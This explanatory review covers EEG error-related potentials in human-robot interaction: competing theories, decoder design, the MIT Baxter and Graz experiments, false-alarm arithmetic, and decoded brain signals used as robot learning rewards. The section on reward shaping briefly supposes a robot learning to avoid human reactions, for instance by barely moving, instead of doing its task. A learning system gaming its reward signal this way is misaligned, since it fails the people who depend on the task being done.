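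The brain response to these knocks was stronger with the robot than with a human partner. The clearest difference reached 2.8 microvolts and came 230–270 milliseconds after the knock, and a smaller one came at around 515–605 milliseconds. This can't be because the robot caused more of the knocks, since the software produced them in both conditions. But people also moved the ball more slowly with the robot, at an average of 159 degrees per second compared with 265 with a human partner, and kept it closer to the track. The difference in brain response remained after the researchers adjusted statistically for the ball's speed and position.

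They speculate that people represent the actions of robots and humans differently. Alternatively, the ball may have run so smoothly with the robot that a sudden knock was more surprising, an effect that adjusting for speed and position wouldn't fully remove. The study was exploratory, with one type of robot and only six pairs of people, so it's hard to choose between these explanations. Still, the study suggests that a detector calibrated on reactions to human partners might need recalibrating for robots.

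### Worse than expected or merely unexpected

In 2002, Clay Holroyd and Michael Coles proposed that the negative waves reflect a *reward prediction error*, the difference between the reward a person receives and the reward they expected:

δ = r − V

Here r is the value of the outcome and V is the value the person expected. Dopamine-releasing cells in the midbrain are thought to compute the difference between the two. When an outcome is worse than expected, dopamine activity falls, and the drop produces a larger negative wave when it reaches the anterior cingulate cortex.

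Stewardson and Sambrook (2021), in *Reward prediction error in the ERP following unconditioned aversive stimuli*, explain that learning methods of this kind generate the error at the earliest sign that the outcome will be better or worse. The mechanic's response should therefore come when the robot passes the aisle, which is the first sign of a delay, rather than when the wrench arrives late.

According to a rival theory, *conflict monitoring*, the brain responds when incompatible actions compete. In the flanker task, a person who has started to press the wrong key may also begin to prepare the right one. Researchers often measure conflict in computer models by multiplying the activations of the two responses. If the activations are 0.9 and 0.1, the product is 0.09, but if both are 0.5, it is 0.25. On this account, the brain reacts to an error because the error tends to leave two responses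 active at once.

William Alexander and Joshua Brown proposed a third account, the *predicted response-outcome model*, in which the medial prefrontal cortex, a region that includes the anterior cingulate, learns what usually follows an action and responds when the prediction fails, whether the outcome is good or bad. The model initially covered only the outcomes of a person's own actions. *A general role for medial prefrontal cortex in event prediction* (Alexander and Brown, 2014) used simulations to show that the model can also learn to predict events that don't depend on those actions. This matters for robots because someone watching a robot often hasn't done anything to cause its behavior.

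The reward account and a purely surprise-based account make different predictions in the following example. Suppose a success is worth 1 and a failure 0, so V is the person's estimate of the chance of success.

| Event | Expected chance of success | Reward prediction error | Size of the error, ignoring its sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unexpected failure | 80% | −0.8 | 0.8 |
| Expected success | 80% | +0.2 | 0.2 |
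| Unexpected success | 20% | +0.8 | 0.8 |
| Expected failure | 20% | −0.2 | 0.2 |

If the negative wave reflects the reward prediction error, it should be largest after an unexpected failure and smallest after an unexpected success. If it reflects surprise, it should be equally large after both. Most robot experiments compare only unexpected failures with expected successes, and a larger wave after the failures would fit either account.

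*Emotional State and Feedback-Related Negativity Induced by Positive, Negative, and Combined Reinforcement* reports an experiment in which 90 people received feedback that was either "correct" or "wrong" and either expected or unexpected. The negative wave, at around 350 milliseconds, was larger after "wrong" than after "correct", and larger after unexpected feedback than after expected. Excluding variance due to the other factors, whether the feedback was "correct" or "wrong" accounted for 58% of the variance in the wave's size, and whether it was expected accounted for 27%. The participants were in four groups that differed in the type of reward or punishment attached to the feedback, which had no significant overall effect.

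Other results are harder to reconcile with the reward account. *The feedback-related negativity reflects “more or less” prediction error* compared wins with omitted wins, and losses with omitted losses. An omitted win is disappointing, so both accounts predict a larger negative wave than after a win. But an omitted loss, which is good news, also produced a larger wave than an actual loss. The wave therefore seemed to follow the absence of a predicted event, welcome or not. In *Modulation of feedback-related negativity during trial-and-error exploration and encoding of behavioral shifts*, Sallet, Camille and Procyk (2013) found a negative wave after both correct and incorrect feedback as 12 people searched for the right answer to a problem by trial and error. The size of the wave varied with what the participants had reason to expect.

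Observing other people's errors provides another test, because an opponent's mistake can benefit the observer. Musco et al. (2025) cite an experiment in which another person's error activated the observer's medial frontal cortex about equally whether the two were cooperating or competing. If the activity depended only on the observer's own gains and losses, it should have differed between the two conditions.

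Part of the disagreement comes from how researchers measure the wave. According to *The impact of emotional feedback in learning easy and difficult tasks* (2025), the wave's average voltage over a period mainly distinguishes good outcomes from bad ones, while the difference between neighboring peaks mainly reflects expectation. This can't explain all of the disagreement, because the experiment with 90 people measured the difference between peaks and still found a larger effect of right and wrong than of expectation. The same paper notes that some researchers now describe the effect as a positive wave after rewards instead of a negative wave after failures. Subtracting the average for one condition from the average for the other gives much the same result in either case.

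Theta activity may be a better measure of surprise than the feedback-related negativity. In *Feedback-Related Negativity and Frontal Midline Theta Reflect Dissociable Processing of Reinforcement*, Rawls, Miskovic and colleagues (2020) recorded EEG while people tried to win money or avoid losing it, with control conditions in which nothing was at stake. The feedback-related negativity varied with the value of the outcome, while theta activity increased when the outcome was unexpected. Since both peak at about the same time, a decoder that uses the whole recording may pick up a mixture of surprise and disappointment.

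### What the theories imply about a person's beliefs

Suppose the mechanic thinks the robot is too weak to lift a gearbox, and it lifts the gearbox easily. The mechanic's mental model is wrong, but the outcome is better than expected. If ErrPs depend on surprise, the robot could detect the mismatch and learn that the mechanic underestimates it. If ErrPs depend on reward prediction errors, the negative wave should shrink, and a detector trained on robot failures would probably miss the event. The robot would then learn when people overestimate it but not when they underestimate it.

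On the conflict-monitoring account, the response depends on what the mechanic was planning to do. If the mechanic had already reached out to help with the gearbox, suddenly having to pull back would create conflict. A bystander across the room with the same belief about the robot's strength would have no competing action to suppress, so the absence of a response in the bystander wouldn't show that they had expected the lift.

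The accounts also bear on whether an ErrP could reflect dislike instead of surprise. After a week of detours, the mechanic expects the delay, so V already includes it and the reward prediction error is close to zero. Under both the reward and surprise accounts, the detour should produce little response, however annoying it is. *Response-based outcome predictions and confidence regulate feedback processing and learning* (2021) raises the possibility that the feedback wave reflects the size of an error even when the person already knows about it. Then the familiar detour could keep producing a response, and the robot might mistake a well-informed but irritated mechanic for one who doesn't know about its arm.

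The same paper examines whether the brain compares the outcome with an average of past feedback or with the person's own prediction about this particular action. It concludes that people's own predictions influence how they process feedback, which is the more useful answer for studying mental models. A mechanic who has seen the robot take the aisle 20 times but knows it is now carrying a ladder should expect a detour today, and a brain response based only on past trips would misrepresent that belief.

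Experimenters can also let each person decide what counts as an error. In *Inferring individual evaluation criteria for reaching trajectories with obstacle avoidance*, 17 people watched a robot arm move back and forth past a wine glass. They released a joystick whenever they thought the arm risked hitting the glass, and the arm then rose to pass over it. This design links the EEG to each person's judgment instead of the researcher's. But that judgment doesn't necessarily show what the person expected, since someone might expect the arm to pass close to the glass and still object to it.

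Error-related potentials may also respond to unexpected timing. *Human striatum is differentially activated by delayed, omitted, and immediate registering feedback* cites evidence that the medial prefrontal cortex responds when an outcome arrives at an unexpected time. A robot that pauses before handing over the right tool might therefore evoke a response without making a mistake. The same paper describes an experiment by Holroyd and colleagues in which people who expected good feedback showed as large a negative wave after neutral feedback as after bad feedback. A signal that the robot's designer considers neutral, such as a status light that doesn't turn green, could have the same effect.

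### Rare errors and the P300

The P300, the response to unusual events that the Arizona State researchers looked for, is a positive wave that typically begins about 300 milliseconds after the event. The event doesn't have to be an error. In *Frontal cortex tracks surprise separately for different sensory modalities*, Wessel and Huber (2019) presented people with sequences of sights and sounds that included occasional unusual ones. The P300 over the front and center of the head varied with how surprising each one was, given what had come before.

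This makes many robot experiments hard to interpret, because the errors that researchers program are usually rare too. *Performance Monitoring Applied to System Supervision* describes the feedback-related negativity as interrupting a positive wave that is most likely the P300. Because the two overlap, a larger P300 can hide some of the negative wave. Kim and Kirchner thought that a strong positive wave had suppressed the first negative wave in their orthosis experiment, but they didn't attribute this to the rarity of the errors.

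*Real-Time Mobile Robot Obstacles Detection and Avoidance Through EEG Signals* (2025) defines an ErrP as a response to an unexpected, randomly presented stimulus that captures the person's attention. A sudden flash would fit that description, so a response to such a stimulus during robot navigation doesn't by itself show that the person thought the robot had chosen a bad route.

One solution is to make good and bad outcomes equally common. *Event-related potential studies of outcome processing and feedback-guided learning* describes how Wolfgang Miltner and colleagues did this. Participants pressed a button when they thought one second had passed since a cue, then learned whether they were close enough. The researchers kept adjusting how close an estimate had to be so that each person was right about half the time. Negative feedback still produced a negative wave about 250 milliseconds later,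 which the rarity of bad outcomes can't explain.

This would be harder to do with robots, because people would soon learn that a robot fails half the time and would stop being surprised when it did. Researchers could instead have a robot fail in most trials and occasionally succeed. If the rare successes produced the same response as rare failures do in ordinary experiments, the response would reflect surprise or rarity rather than failure.

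Surprise at a rare event is still evidence of an expectation, so the P300 has some use for studying mental models. But the expectation may reflect little more than how often the person has seen each kind of event. After watching 80 correct movements and 20 wrong ones, a person can be surprised by a wrong movement simply because most movements in the session looked different, without having any belief about what the robot knows or can do.

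The planned Director-task experiment by Rihet and colleagues could avoid part of this problem by comparing misinterpretations with failures to take the person's perspective. If the two kinds of error are equally rare, a difference between the brain responses can't come from rarity alone. It could still come from visual differences, such as where the robot's arm goes.

People also respond when an AI system disagrees with them and nobody tells them who is right. In an experiment on trust, 34 people judged whether images of faces were real or AI-generated. An AI's supposed verdict appeared 300 milliseconds after each judgment, but the researchers had programmed it to disagree 25% of the time. The participants were right only about half the time, no better than guessing, so they had little basis for knowing whether the AI was wrong.

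Disagreement produced a negative wave that peaked at about 290 milliseconds and differed from the response to agreement by 1.3 microvolts. It also produced a late positive wave that peaked at 700 milliseconds and differed by 3.1 microvolts. Disagreement was a third as common as agreement, so the positive wave may partly have been an ordinary P300 response to rare events. But disagreement produced mainly the earlier negative wave after people judged a face to be fake, and mainly the later positive wave after they judged it to be real. Rarity doesn't easily explain that difference, unless disagreement was much rarer after one judgment than the other.

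This experiment separates disagreement from obvious error better than most robot studies do. A person may have thought the AI was wrong, doubted their own judgment, or noticed the less common result. Any of these could change their view of the AI, but in different directions.

### Workload and boredom

People's brains respond less to errors when they are busy with something else. John, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Prediction of cognitive conflict during unexpected robot behavior*, had 24 people do mental arithmetic while guiding an industrial robot arm in a simulated abrasive-blasting task, moving its nozzle toward targets on a screen. The arithmetic ranged from one-digit problems, such as 9 − 1, to three-digit problems that required carrying or borrowing, such as 135 + 168. In a third of the trials, the arm stopped at an invisible obstacle three-fifths of the way to the target.

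As the arithmetic became harder, the negative wave after the stop and the positive wave that followed both shrank. The researchers interpret this as reduced awareness of the error, which seems plausible because participants also identified fewer targets correctly when the arithmetic was hard.

The brain response may also have shrunk because participants pushed the arm less hard and moved it more slowly during difficult arithmetic, so they probably felt a gentler jolt when it stopped. People who pushed harder tended to produce larger brain responses, with correlations of −0.64 for the negative wave and 0.79 for the positive one. (The first is negative because a stronger negative wave has a lower voltage.) The screen also turned black when the arm reached the obstacle, so some of the response may have been to the screen, but this wouldn't explain why the response shrank unless people also paid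 less attention to the screen during difficult arithmetic.

A busy person's lack of response is only weak evidence that they expected what the robot did, as it is with people who often don't show surprise. To allow for this, the robot would need to know whether the person was busy. John and colleagues found that a neural network could predict the size of both waves from the two seconds of EEG before the stop, so the earlier EEG may contain the information the robot needs.

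Having too little to do may weaken the response as well. In *Characteristics of error-related potentials during large-scale maze exploration by humans and robots*, Fuji and Natsume (2024) had people guide an autonomous robot through a large maze. The robot consulted them at intersections, but 30% of the time it went a different way from the one they chose. In the second half of the task, ErrPs and theta activity became weaker, and a neural network classified the responses less accurately. Some participants said they were bored, and the researchers suggest that boredom caused the change.

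Participants may also have come to expect disobedience. By the second half, they had seen the robot ignore them many times, and if they had learned that it did so at almost a third of intersections, they should have been less surprised each time. If so, the ErrP was tracking a real change in their mental model of the robot, whereas boredom would make it a poorer measure of that model. Asking participants during the task how often they expected the robot to disobey would help distinguish the two explanations.

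Theta activity doesn't settle the question, because both explanations predict a decline. The blasting experiment also complicates using theta as a measure of surprise, because theta after the unexpected stop increased as the arithmetic became harder, even though the ErrP shrank. A robot that relied on theta alone might classify a busy operator as more surprised when the operator was mostly struggling with the arithmetic.

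## Detecting a single brain response while the robot acts

To change what it is doing in time after surprising someone, a robot has to detect a single brain response, a wave of a few microvolts, in a second or less of noisy recording. Researchers have done this in laboratories, most reliably when they know exactly when the surprising event happened and have already recorded the same person for a while.

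### From electrodes to a decision

In a typical experiment at Graz University of Technology in Austria, Lopes-Dias, Sburlea and Müller-Putz (2019, *Online asynchronous decoding of error-related potentials*) had 15 people steer a robot arm toward a target by moving one hand on a table. In 30% of the trials, the arm suddenly stopped following the hand and rose five centimeters. The researchers recorded from 61 electrodes on the scalp and three around the eyes. Some decoders need fewer. At MIT, Salazar-Gomez, DelPreto and colleagues (2017, *Correcting Robot Mistakes in Real Time Using EEG Signals*) recorded from 48 electrodes but used only the nine in the middle of the head, where the response is strongest and blinks interfere less.

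The next step is to remove voltage changes that are too fast or too slow to belong to the response. The Graz group kept frequencies between 1 and 10 cycles per second. A live decoder normally needs a *causal* filter, which uses only the samples recorded so far, but such filters delay and distort the wave. Batzianoulis, Iwane and colleagues (2021), in *Customizing skills for assistive robotic manipulators*, found that after causal filtering their averaged response no longer looked like a typical ErrP. Running a filter forward and then backward through the recording preserves the timing, but it requires samples recorded later. Wyman and Hirshfield (2026), in *ERP-XTTN*, warn that a live system can't reproduce accuracy figures obtained this way. The MIT group could filter without the delay only because its decoder stored 800 milliseconds of EEG before filtering any of it.

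Blinks and eye movements produce much larger voltages than an ErrP. Before the experiment, the Graz group recorded participants deliberately moving their eyes, estimated how the resulting voltages spread across the scalp, and subtracted them from later recordings. Participants also had to keep looking at the target, which would be hard for a mechanic whose natural reaction is to look from the robot to the aisle and back.

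Other movements can mislead a decoder because they occur along with the error response. In Batzianoulis and colleagues' experiment, people released a joystick when a robot arm seemed likely to hit a glass. A decoder could have learned to recognize the hand movement instead of the error response, and it would then fail with anyone who kept still. The researchers therefore ran a control experiment in which participants only watched while someone else held the joystick. They also found that the main change in the middle of the head was in theta activity, which is typical of error responses, rather than in the rhythms associated with movement.

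The decoder then cuts out a window of EEG at a fixed delay after onset. The Graz group used a 450-millisecond window that started 300 milliseconds after the arm began to rise. The arm rose about 210 milliseconds after the software had registered the error, so a window timed from the software's record would have started much too early for a response that peaked at around 350 milliseconds. The MIT group avoided this problem by attaching a push-button switch to the underside of the robot's arm. The table held the switch down until the arm lifted, so the switch's release marked the start of the movement more precisely than a software message could.

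The Graz group sampled 61 electrodes 500 times a second, so a 450-millisecond window contained almost 14,000 voltages, but they had only 240 trials for training each person's decoder. Most of these voltages are redundant because neighboring electrodes and successive samples record much the same signal. The group used principal component analysis, which replaces correlated measurements with a smaller number of combinations. About 140 combinations preserved 99% of the variation.

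These combinations are the features x₁, x₂ and so on. A simple classifier multiplies each one by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

It learns the weights and the constant b from trials that researchers have labelled as errors or correct actions. The decoder raises an alarm if the score, or a probability calculated from it, exceeds a threshold. A lower threshold catches more errors but causes more false alarms. The MIT group chose the threshold that minimized

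√(0.7 × (1 − hit rate)² + 0.3 × (false-alarm rate)²)

This puts more weight on catching errors, because a robot's uncorrected mistake could hurt someone.

Learning the weights takes time for each new user. The MIT group used 50 trials, which took nine minutes, and retrained the decoder as the session went on. The Graz group used eight of its 12 blocks of trials for calibration.

Nearly all of the delay in detecting a brain response comes from waiting for the response itself. Robohub's *Mind control* (2017), an article from the MIT laboratory, reported that the system classified brain waves in 10 to 30 milliseconds. Collecting them took another 800 milliseconds, so the full delay was a little over 0.8 seconds. A mobile robot moving at one meter per second would travel more than 80 centimeters in that time. Faster computers wouldn't help much, since the five decoders that Wyman and Hirshfield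 compared took only 0.18 to 2.82 milliseconds per trial on an ordinary consumer processor.

### Reversing a robot's choice

Salazar-Gomez and colleagues used their decoder to correct Baxter, a two-armed robot with a screen for a face. In each trial, a light showed the participant which of two targets was correct. Baxter then moved its arm sideways toward one of them, choosing correctly 70% of the time. If the decoder detected an ErrP in the EEG that followed, Baxter displayed an embarrassed face and reached for the other target.

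Only five of the 12 participants took part in the version where their EEG controlled the robot, and the researchers excluded one of the five because he had been meditating. When they analyzed the sessions afterward, with all of each person's data available for training, the decoder was right in 64% of trials. Chance was 56%, which they estimated by shuffling the labels. Live performance was worse because the decoder had fewer trials to learn from.

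Baxter chose between two targets and switched whenever the decoder detected an error, so it ended up at the right target exactly when the decoder was right. It would have done slightly better without the EEG, because its first choice was right about 70% of the time and the decoder was right 64% of the time. This is partly because the researchers had set the decoder's threshold to favor catching errors. The experiment shows that a brain response can redirect a robot within a second, but not that the redirection made this robot more accurate.

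Participants also reacted when the system misread them. If Baxter abandoned a correct choice or stuck with a wrong one, a second ErrP often followed, with about twice the average amplitude of the first. In trials where Baxter's first choice had been correct, the researchers could decode the second response with 86.5% accuracy, compared with 58% by chance. Accuracy across all trials was 74%, which might have let Baxter perform slightly better than a robot that ignored the EEG. However, the researchers decoded the second response only after the sessions. Timing it live is harder because the arm is already in the air, so a switch under it can't register when the second movement begins.

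The second response also concerns a different expectation. Participants first reacted to Baxter choosing the wrong target, and then to Baxter not acting on their judgment when they had reason to believe it would. The researchers suggest that the participants' active involvement made the second response stronger.

Reversing Baxter's choice made sense in this task because the light had shown participants the right answer, so when they disagreed with the robot, it was wrong. The same rule would fail in the workshop, where the mechanic reacts to a correct decision.

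### Why a fairly good detector can be useless

Suppose a robot takes 100 actions, 20 of them wrong, and its detector has a hit rate of 0.8 and a false-alarm rate of 0.2. The detector catches 0.8 × 20 = 16 errors but also flags 0.2 × 80 = 16 correct actions, so half of all alarms are false. If the robot has two options and switches at every alarm, it corrects 16 mistakes and makes 16 new ones. It is right 80 times out of 100, the same as without the detector.

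More generally, let *e* be the share of actions that are wrong, *h* the hit rate and *f* the false-alarm rate. Switching at every alarm helps only if it corrects more mistakes than it creates:

e × h > (1 − e) × f, or h / f > (1 − e) / e

A decoder must be more accurate before a robot should act on its output if the robot rarely makes mistakes. For Baxter, which was wrong 30% of the time, the decoder's hit rate had to be at least 2.3 times its false-alarm rate. For a robot that is wrong 5% of the time, it would have to be 19 times as high.

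A second check can make the robot more accurate. Suppose the robot in the first example then looks for a reaction to its final choice, using a detector with a hit rate of 0.9 and a false-alarm rate of 0.1. It corrects 18 of the 20 actions that are still wrong but mistakenly changes eight of the 80 that are right, so it ends up right 90 times out of 100.

The robot can also respond to an alarm less drastically, by stopping and asking for help. A false alarm then delays the robot by a few seconds instead of causing a mistake.

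### Adding muscle signals

The MIT researchers took this approach in 2018. In *Plug-and-Play Supervisory Control Using Muscle and Brain Signals*, DelPreto, Salazar-Gomez and colleagues had Baxter move a power drill toward one of three targets on a mock aircraft fuselage. If the decoder found an ErrP, Baxter stopped and waited for the supervisor to select the correct target by flexing a wrist to the left or right. Electrodes on the forearm detected these gestures from muscle activity (electromyography, or EMG). If the decoder found no ErrP, Baxter carried on, but the supervisor could still stop it at any time with a gesture.

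Seven people used the system, which combined brain and muscle signals. Baxter's first choice was correct in 69.5% of trials, and after any corrections it reached the right target in 97.3%. The EEG contributed very little to this improvement. Achanccaray and colleagues report that ErrP detection was only about 54% accurate.

DelPreto and colleagues say the decoder was about equally accurate for errors and correct choices, so its hit rate was probably near 0.54 and its false-alarm rate near 0.46. In 100 trials with 30 wrong choices, such a decoder would stop Baxter at about 16 wrong choices and 32 right ones. A robot that stopped at random equally often would catch 14 or 15 of the wrong choices. The supervisor could use gestures to correct the errors the decoder missed, and had to use them to select the right target even when the decoder caught an error.

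The gesture detector was much more reliable. In about five hours of recording, it reported only 17 gestures that nobody had made. It missed some real gestures, especially when people made several in quick succession, but the supervisor could repeat the gesture.

The EEG didn't appear to save time either. Trials took 8.2 seconds longer than uninterrupted ones when the EEG stopped the robot and the supervisor then corrected it, and 5.6 seconds longer when the EEG missed the error and the supervisor interrupted with a gesture. This isn't a controlled comparison, since the number of gestures needed could vary. Participants did gesture-only trials just to practice and provide data while Baxter stood idle, so the experiment can't show how well they would have done without EEG.

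The best argument for keeping the EEG is that a better decoder could be faster than gestures. It would reach a decision about 0.8 seconds after the robot's arm moved. The system took about 1.1 seconds to recognize a gesture after the supervisor's hand started moving, and the supervisor first had to decide to make one. The 2018 decoder was also at a disadvantage because it had learned from only three earlier recording sessions, none with the people who used it.

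### What the 2026 review adds

The 54% from this experiment is the lowest average among the 13 laboratory studies that Achanccaray and colleagues reviewed in May 2026. The highest, 87.2%, came from a study in which a robot arm learned what people's gestures meant. Decoders reached about 82% in a guessing game with a humanoid robot and 79% with a simulated wheelchair, but only about 60% when people watched an arm move along a grid.

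These differences don't show which decoder is best, because the tasks, equipment and number of errors all varied. Five of the studies analysed the data after the session, so the robot didn't have to act on the result. The review says that only two participants tested the EEG part of the 2018 Baxter system, but DelPreto and colleagues report results for all seven.

Achanccaray and colleagues left out papers that were only about building decoders. Their figures therefore cover attempts to use ErrPs in human-robot collaboration and give little information about how well the best current decoders can perform.

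### When the onset is unknown

Baxter's decoder checked for a brain response once per trial, at a moment marked by a switch. When a surprise can come at any point in a robot's journey, a decoder has to check a *sliding window*, a short stretch of recording that moves forward in small steps, for a response at each step.

This creates many more opportunities for false alarms. A decoder that makes one decision a second and has a false-alarm rate of 5% will raise 0.05 × 3,600 = 180 false alarms an hour. If the robot surprises the mechanic ten times in that hour and the decoder catches every one, about 95% of its alarms are still false. To reduce false alarms to five an hour, the rate would have to be about 0.14%.

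The Graz group's 2019 experiment was the first to detect ErrPs live without knowing when they began, according to Lopes-Dias and colleagues. They had earlier worked on recordings of people steering a cursor, as *Feel Your Reach* describes. Their decoder examined a new window every 18 milliseconds, or about 200,000 an hour, and raised an alarm only if two in a row exceeded the threshold. When it detected an error, the robot arm came back down and the participant regained control.

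On average, the decoder succeeded in 70% of error trials, meaning it raised no alarm before the error and at least one after it. It raised no alarm in 86.8% of correct trials, but each correct trial lasted only about two seconds. At the same rate, an hour of continuous movement would bring more than 200 false alarms. The 70% figure may slightly overstate how well the decoder detected errors, because an alarm counted as a success even if it came seconds after the error, and some of these late alarms may have occurred by chance.

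To avoid interruptions, the researchers had the robot ignore any detection that came when no error had occurred, so participants never experienced the false alarms. A robot outside the experiment couldn't do this, because it wouldn't know which alarms were false, and if it kept stopping for no reason, that would itself surprise people.

Batzianoulis and colleagues decoded the same 13 people's responses with and without a known onset. In the live sessions, accuracy was 83% with windows aligned to the release of the joystick and 70% with sliding windows. Only about one trial in six contained an error, so classifying every trial as error-free would have given a plain accuracy of about 84%, and the drop of 13 percentage points is more informative than either figure alone. Detection came on average 0.76 seconds after people released the joystick, and they must have noticed the problem before releasing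 it.

In 2022, Kim, Maurus and colleagues at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) reported a much higher figure in *Continuous ErrP detections during multimodal human-robot interaction*. They showed nine people a simulation of a humanoid robot at a base on the Moon. The robot named a tool, spent about five seconds moving its arm toward a workbench, and then pointed at one of three tools. It pointed at the wrong one in a third of the trials. Some people might guess the robot's choice as soon as its arm moved, and others only when it pointed.

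The researchers therefore trained the decoder on windows measured forward from the start of the arm movement and backward from the start of the gesture. They then applied it to a 0.9-second window every 0.05 seconds. Average balanced accuracy was 91%, with individual results between 80% and 97%.

The DFKI decoder wouldn't necessarily beat the Graz one, because it was scored more leniently. Kim and colleagues scored only the windows that ended in a chosen two-second period, when the arm's position made the robot's choice clear. They also scored each window separately, whereas in Graz a single false alarm made the whole trial count as a failure. If the DFKI decoder's false-alarm rate was about 9%, then at 20 windows a second it would wrongly flag nearly two windows every second, although many of these windows would overlap and could count as one alarm. The simulated robot didn't respond to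 the detections, so the experiment didn't test whether they were good enough to correct it.

Another option is to add a signal that marks when the decoder should check for a response. *Errare machinale est*, a 2014 review, mentions experiments that added separate signals to continuous movement so that researchers could align the EEG to them. A workshop robot could beep when it commits to a route, and its decoder would then make one decision per trip instead of thousands. But this would work only for surprises about the robot's choice of route, because no beep would mark a later event such as the robot bumping into a shelf.

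### New people and new tasks

Calibration is a nuisance for the user and can take up much of a session. The decoder has to learn what the person's response to an error looks like, so the robot must make mistakes on purpose or the researchers must wait for real ones. A decoder trained on other people's responses would avoid this, but one performed badly in the 2018 Baxter experiment.

The Graz group had more success with a decoder trained on the 15 people from its 2019 experiment. In *Online asynchronous detection of error-related potentials*, Lopes-Dias, Sburlea and colleagues (2020) tested it on 16 new people, eight of whom had spinal cord injuries. It succeeded in 56.4% of error trials for the people without injuries and 46.9% for those with injuries. These figures are lower than the 70% from 2019, but the scoring was stricter because the alarm now had to come within 1.5 seconds. The decoder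 performed above chance for 11 of the 16 people.

A personal decoder did better in a later analysis of the same recordings, at 71.5% and 55.0%. These figures are somewhat optimistic because the researchers chose each person's best threshold after seeing the results. Even so, a personal decoder wouldn't have helped three of the five people for whom the general one failed. Four of the participants with spinal cord injuries had no clear ErrP, even in their averaged recordings. For such people, the lack of a detected response is almost no evidence of whether the robot did what they expected.

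The general decoder still involved some calibration. Everyone started with the same threshold, and the researchers adjusted it for each person after each of the first three blocks. But participants could use the system from the first trial, which they couldn't have done with a personal decoder.

The timing of the brain response can change between tasks, which can make a decoder harder to reuse. In *Teaching brain-machine interfaces as an alternative paradigm to neuroprosthetics control*, online accuracy was similar in three experiments, at 73.8%, 72.5% and 74.3%. The size of the response did not differ significantly between them, but its timing did. A decoder trained on responses that peak at 300 milliseconds may therefore miss the same response when errors in a new task take longer to recognize.

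More recent studies often test decoders on people left out of the training data. *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* and *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* (2025) both train EEGNet, a small neural network, on data from 11 people and use its output for a twelfth as feedback for robot learning.

In June 2026, Wyman and Hirshfield published a comparison of five decoders under conditions close to those of a practical device. The decoders used three electrodes, a causal filter and no training data from the person being tested. They measured performance by the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), the probability that a decoder scores a randomly chosen error trial higher than a randomly chosen correct trial. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

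On data from 11 people in a human-robot interaction experiment, the five decoders scored between 0.83 and 0.86, with EEGNet scoring highest. On ErrP recordings from another six people, they scored between 0.73 and 0.79. The 2017 Baxter decoder scored 0.65 offline even though it had each person's own data, but its task was different. Decoders can apparently perform fairly well with three electrodes and no calibration.

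An AUROC of 0.86 is still too low for a robot to act on every alarm. If the scores for error and correct trials follow bell curves of equal width, it corresponds to a hit rate of about 0.78 with a false-alarm rate of 0.22. That is slightly worse than the detector in the earlier example, where half the alarms were false when 20% of actions were wrong. The decoders were also given the onset time, so the comparison doesn't show how well they would work on continuous recordings.

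Wyman and Hirshfield also examined their decoder's false alarms, the correct trials it had flagged as errors. The average EEG in these trials looked like a weaker version of a real ErrP. Some resemblance is inevitable because the decoder flags anything that looks like an ErrP, including noise that happens to resemble one. But some people may have been surprised by a correct action, and the scoring counts any such reaction as a false alarm.

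## Experiments in which robots learn from brain responses

A detector that makes too many mistakes to correct a robot immediately may still be accurate enough to teach it. In *reinforcement learning*, a robot receives a numerical reward for each action it tries and gradually learns to choose the actions that bring the most reward. It can average over many reactions to the same action, so a single false alarm has little effect. Several groups have used decoded error-related potentials (ErrPs) as rewards, some with live EEG and others with older recordings.

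### Turning a brain response into a reward

The simplest reward is −1 if the decoder finds an ErrP and +1 if it doesn't. This discards information, because many decoders also compute the probability p that the response was an ErrP. The reward can use p instead, for example as 0.5 − p. If the decoder is nearly undecided, with p = 0.55, the robot gets a penalty of 0.05 instead of 1.

The reward could also be set to 1 − p. This makes no difference for a single decision, because it raises every action's reward by the same 0.5. It can matter in a task with many steps, because 1 − p is never negative. If the task ends when the robot succeeds, a robot that collects a little reward at every step can earn more by taking longer to finish.

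The brain signal doesn't have to be the only reward. In reward shaping, the robot receives

total reward = task reward + α × brain reward

where α is the weight of the human feedback. The task reward is often *sparse*, meaning that the robot gets something only when it reaches the goal. A robot that starts out moving at random may never get there, and so has nothing to learn from. Feedback along the way can help, but if α is too large, the robot may learn to avoid reactions instead of doing the task. An arm that barely moves probably won't alarm anyone.

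### What decoder errors do to the reward

Suppose the decoder misses a share m of the ErrPs that follow wrong actions and raises a false alarm after a share f of right actions. With rewards of +1 and −1, the average rewards are

wrong action: −(1 − m) + m = 2m − 1

right action: (1 − f) − f = 1 − 2f

The gap between the average rewards for right and wrong actions is 2(1 − m − f), where m is the miss rate and f is the false-alarm rate. A perfect decoder gives a gap of 2. With a hit rate of 0.8 and a false-alarm rate of 0.2, the gap is 1.2, and with rates of 0.6 and 0.4 it is 0.4. Right actions earn more on average as long as m + f is below 1, or equivalently, as long as balanced accuracy is above 50%.

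The formula doesn't include how often the robot makes mistakes, which is why learning tolerates detector errors better than immediate correction does. When 20% of a robot's choices are wrong, switching at every alarm from the 0.8/0.2 detector doesn't reduce its error rate, but the robot would still learn fairly quickly from the same detector which choices are right.

A robot learns more slowly from a poor detector. Suppose it must try a right and a wrong action until the difference between their average rewards is twice its standard error. It needs about four tries of each action with the 0.8/0.2 detector and 48 with the 0.6/0.4 detector.

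This assumes that the decoder is equally reliable in every situation. But the gap depends on the miss rate for one particular wrong action and the false-alarm rate for the right action that competes with it. Xu, Agarwal and colleagues (2020), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning using EEG-based Implicit Human Feedback*, found that these rates vary. People watched a software agent move through a maze, and the decoder recognized 77% of mistakes in which the agent moved to a wrong square and 72% of those in which it failed to move. Across individual mistakes, accuracy averaged 75% with a standard deviation of 13 percentage points. If accuracy for one mistake were two standard deviations below average, its miss rate would be about 0.51. With a false-alarm rate of 0.25, the gap would shrink to 0.48 but stay positive.

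The workshop detour is a much worse case because it is the right route but surprises the mechanic. The 0.8/0.2 detector fires on 80% of detours and 20% of trips down the aisle, so the detour earns an average reward of −0.6 and the aisle +0.6. The robot therefore learns the wrong route, and a better decoder would only make it learn that route faster.

### Which action earned the reward

A robot also has to work out which of its actions earned a reward, which is called the *credit assignment* problem. If the workshop robot adjusts its course ten times a second and the decoder needs 0.8 seconds after onset, the robot will have made eight more adjustments by the time the reward arrives. If the mechanic takes another second to look up, the robot will have made 18. The decision that caused the surprise may have come even earlier, because the robot chose the detour before it set off.

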